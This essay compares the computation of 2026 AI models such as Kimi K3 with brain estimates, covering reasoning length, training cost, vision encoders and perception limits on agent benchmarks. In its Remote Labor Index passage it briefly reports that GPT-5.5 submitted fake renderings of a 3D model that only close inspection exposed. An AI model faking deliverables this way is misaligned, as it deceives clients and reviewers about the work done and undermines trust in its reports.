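The memory figures assume that each parameter takes 4 bits, the format Moonshot AI uses for Kimi K3. A sixth of one card could do the arithmetic, but holding the model would take nearly 60 cards, so an estimate based only on FLOP/s would leave out most of the hardware this model needs. Byrnes could still be right that a better program would fit on one card, since Kimi K3 stores 14 times as much as his revised limit for a human brain.

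### Long reasoning and many copies

Models also need many tokens to solve hard problems. Kimi K2.5 generated an average of 25,000 tokens for each AIME problem. This takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about eight minutes at 50 tokens a second. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in 1.6 seconds.

A student has about 12 minutes per problem, in which the same brain would do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 450 times as much as the model. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it would do about 4.5 times as much. The real difference is smaller, because the 2*N* rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones. After tens of thousands of tokens, that work can double the model's computation.

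Newer models may take much longer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of nine tests. It wrote 275 million tokens in total, almost four times as many as the median competing system. We can't convert the token count into FLOP without knowing how many parameters the model uses.

Developers also run several copies at once. Kimi K2.5 can divide a job among copies of itself, which raised its score on a test of broad web searches from 72.7% to 79.0% and made the searches up to 4.5 times as fast. About 300 copies of Kimi K2.5, or 80 of Kimi K3, would use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A large team of agents could therefore use more computation than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, even though each agent uses very little.

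Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, or 6*N* FLOP. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the original language model learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, and Kimi K2.5 then learned from about 15 trillion more, including images. That comes to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the final stages of training. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 20 years would use 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. On these figures, running Kimi K2.5 takes about 1/300 as much computation as running a brain, but training it took about nine times as much as the brain would use in those 20 years.

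### Whole brain or language cortex?

It may be unfair to compare a language model with a whole brain, since a brain also has to see and control a body. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Jacob Cannell argues that GPT-3 should be compared with the parts of the cortex that process language. He thinks GPT-3 and those parts compute mostly the same thing, because both learn by predicting words. In his view, making GPT-3 bigger would be like enlarging only someone's language cortex, which wouldn't produce general intelligence.

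Cannell cites several studies that matched activity inside language models with recordings from people's brains. Byrnes doubts that these matches show that the models and brains work the same way. He asks us to imagine that visual cortex works exactly like a convolutional network, which uses the same edge detector in every part of a picture, but that scientists have only thought of simpler networks that learn each part separately. The scientists would probably find similar features at similar stages of visual cortex and the simpler networks, and wrongly conclude that the brain was one of those networks. Another commenter thought one of the studies Cannell cites showed only that certain parts of the brain and the model respond to the same words.

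Byrnes had already adjusted for the size of the language areas by comparing GPT-3 with only a tenth of the cortex. He and Cannell still disagree, mostly about why the brain has so many synapses. Cannell estimates that language cortex uses 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP to learn, while training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and almost a thousand times as much text. He thinks the brain uses a very large network because experience is scarce, whereas AI companies have plenty of text and prefer smaller networks that are cheaper to run. Kimi K2.5 takes little compute to run and a lot to train, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

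Using a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate would make Kimi K3's share about an eighth instead of an eightieth. Language cortex is too small a part of the brain to compare with the models of 2026. People use parietal and prefrontal areas for arithmetic, as Kanjlia's scans showed, and these models do much harder mathematics. Van Essen assigns 51% of the cortex to neither the senses nor movement, and Kimi K3 needs about a fortieth as much computation as that part.

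The models could be more efficient than the brain, or Carlsmith's figure could be too high. With Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain, Kimi K3 would need slightly more than a tenth as much compute as the brain. We can't tell from these ratios which explanation is right.

### How much of a model is for seeing?

Most models that process images have a separate image encoder. It divides a picture into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into something like tokens, and the main network processes them along with the words.

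NVIDIA (2026) gives the size of Kimi K2.5's encoder as 400 million parameters. *ScreenAI* (2024), which describes an older system for understanding screens and diagrams, gives a very different proportion:

| System | Image encoder, parameters | Whole system, parameters | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenAI, largest version | 1.69 billion | 4.62 billion | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 with an added encoder | 0.42 billion | 743 billion | 0.06% |
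| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 billion | 1,040 billion | 0.04% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.4 billion | 2,800 billion | 0.014% |

Moonshot AI nearly tripled the size of its model between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 but kept the vision encoder the same size. Even if we count only the parameters a model uses for each token, the encoder is equivalent to 1.3% of Kimi K2.5 and 0.4% of Kimi K3. By comparison, visual cortex is 27% of human cortex.

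These percentages greatly understate how much computing vision takes, because the main network has to process the image too. If a picture becomes 1,000 tokens and the encoder processes four patches for each token, the encoder does about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, while Kimi K2.5's main network does 6.4 × 10¹³. The encoder therefore does only about 5% of the computing.

Video takes even more computation. Kimi K2.5 combines frames in groups of four, so ten frames a second of this size would become 2,500 tokens a second. Processing them would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, including the encoder, or 60 times as much as writing 50 tokens a second. The figure depends on how many tokens we assume for each frame, but a system that processes video continuously could easily use most of its computation for perception, as Moravec would have expected.

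Leaving out vision would therefore save current AI systems almost no memory but could save them a great deal of processing. Leaving out sensory cortex lowers the brain estimates by about half at most, assuming that every unit of tissue needs the same amount of hardware, but those estimates don't separate memory from processing.

Much of the processing might be unnecessary, though. Lee and colleagues added an encoder to GLM-5.2 and investigated where the network recognises objects. They trained only the adapter, which has 50 million parameters, and kept the encoder and the main network fixed. When they corrected for what the later layers would do, they could identify a dog on grass from the network's activity at layer 12 of 78. A common method of interpreting that activity had seemed to show that the network recognised the dog only in its middle layers, but that method reads every layer as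 if it were the last one.

They could also separate objects from their backgrounds almost perfectly using the adapter's output, before the main network had processed it. So the small encoder and adapter seem to do most of the object recognition, while the main network mostly connects the result to words. If this holds for harder visual tasks, developers might be able to process images without sending every patch through hundreds of billions of parameters.

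### Does learning to see improve reasoning?

Kimi K2.5 improved slightly on text tests after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, which rewarded it for correct answers. Its scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond. Its score on a test of understanding long documents rose by a similar amount. The Kimi Team thinks that visual practice helped the model extract structured information.

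That may be true, but the report doesn't compare the visual training with an equal amount of extra training on text. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so the improvement there is equivalent to about four more correct answers.

In a more controlled experiment, the team trained three versions of a model on the same amounts of text and images but introduced the images at different times. Images made up a tenth of the training data in each case. The scores for reasoning in text were almost identical:

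| When images were introduced | Text reasoning | Text knowledge | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 58.5 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Halfway through | 58.6 | 43.9 | 40.7 |
| After 80% of training | 57.8 | 43.1 | 39.0 |

Early images helped mostly with vision and a little with knowledge. If a model needed to see to form good concepts, we might expect them to help more with text reasoning. But the experiment didn't include a version without images, so it can't show what vision adds overall.

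Training on text seems to help vision more than the reverse. Kimi K2.5 learned to use tools on images by training on text-only examples. Adding visual examples at that stage made the results much worse, possibly because the visual examples weren't as good. *Mage-VL* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a different model. Replacing visual instruction with text-only mathematics and programming, before reinforcement learning on images, raised the model's average score across 24 image tests.

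These results suggest that much of what a model needs for visual reasoning isn't visual. Both models had already learned to connect images with text, so the results don't show that a model can learn to see by reading. None of these experiments compares two large models that differ only in whether they were trained with images, which would be the best test of whether perception improves reasoning.

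### Where perception still holds AI back

*Gym-V* (2026) describes an experiment that separates seeing a problem from solving it. AI agents learned two puzzles and two games, either from images alone or from images with written descriptions. The descriptions helped in all four. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent made little progress with images alone but quickly learned to play almost perfectly with descriptions. It could learn to solve the puzzle but had trouble reading it from the pixels.

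The strongest models have similar difficulties. In July 2026, Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 94% and 96% on mathematics problems with pictures. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of elementary visual skills, they scored between 57% and 60%. The tests may not be equally hard for people, but these models can solve difficult problems about some pictures while making basic mistakes about others.

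Existing AI systems do better on visual tasks when they can write programs to analyse an image. On ZeroBench, a very difficult visual test, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% of the questions without programming tools and 46% with them. A question counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A program can enlarge part of a picture or count its pixels, so the model can replace some perception with calculation.

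Some visual weaknesses may come from a lack of training rather than hardware. When Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 an encoder, its accuracy at judging spatial relations rose by 24 percentage points. But on tasks that required comparing several images, it improved by only 1.8 points, and 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer. The team had trained the adapter only on single images. In a further experiment, 1,000 training examples raised the model's accuracy at finding matching points in different pictures from 26% to 56%, without adding any parameters.

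*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

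The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At least some of the July improvement came from checking the work better. A second agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the client's instructions, and sent the work back if it found mistakes.

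This kind of checking is hard for AI. To judge a design, an agent has to open it in the right software, look at it from different angles and notice what a client would dislike. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could tell they were fake only by opening the model and examining its shape. When researchers replaced human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high.

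But perception can't explain all the failures. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Freelance projects are also long and have many parts, so an agent that sees everything correctly can still forget an instruction or misunderstand what the client wants.

Robots need perception that is fast as well as accurate. In the tests O'Shei describes, Claude Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answer. That delay is acceptable for a mathematical proof but far too long for catching a falling cup. A robot could use a smaller, faster network for urgent movements and leave planning to a large model, but it would still need computing power for continuous perception. At the video rate assumed earlier, Kimi K2.5 would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to process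 the video alone.
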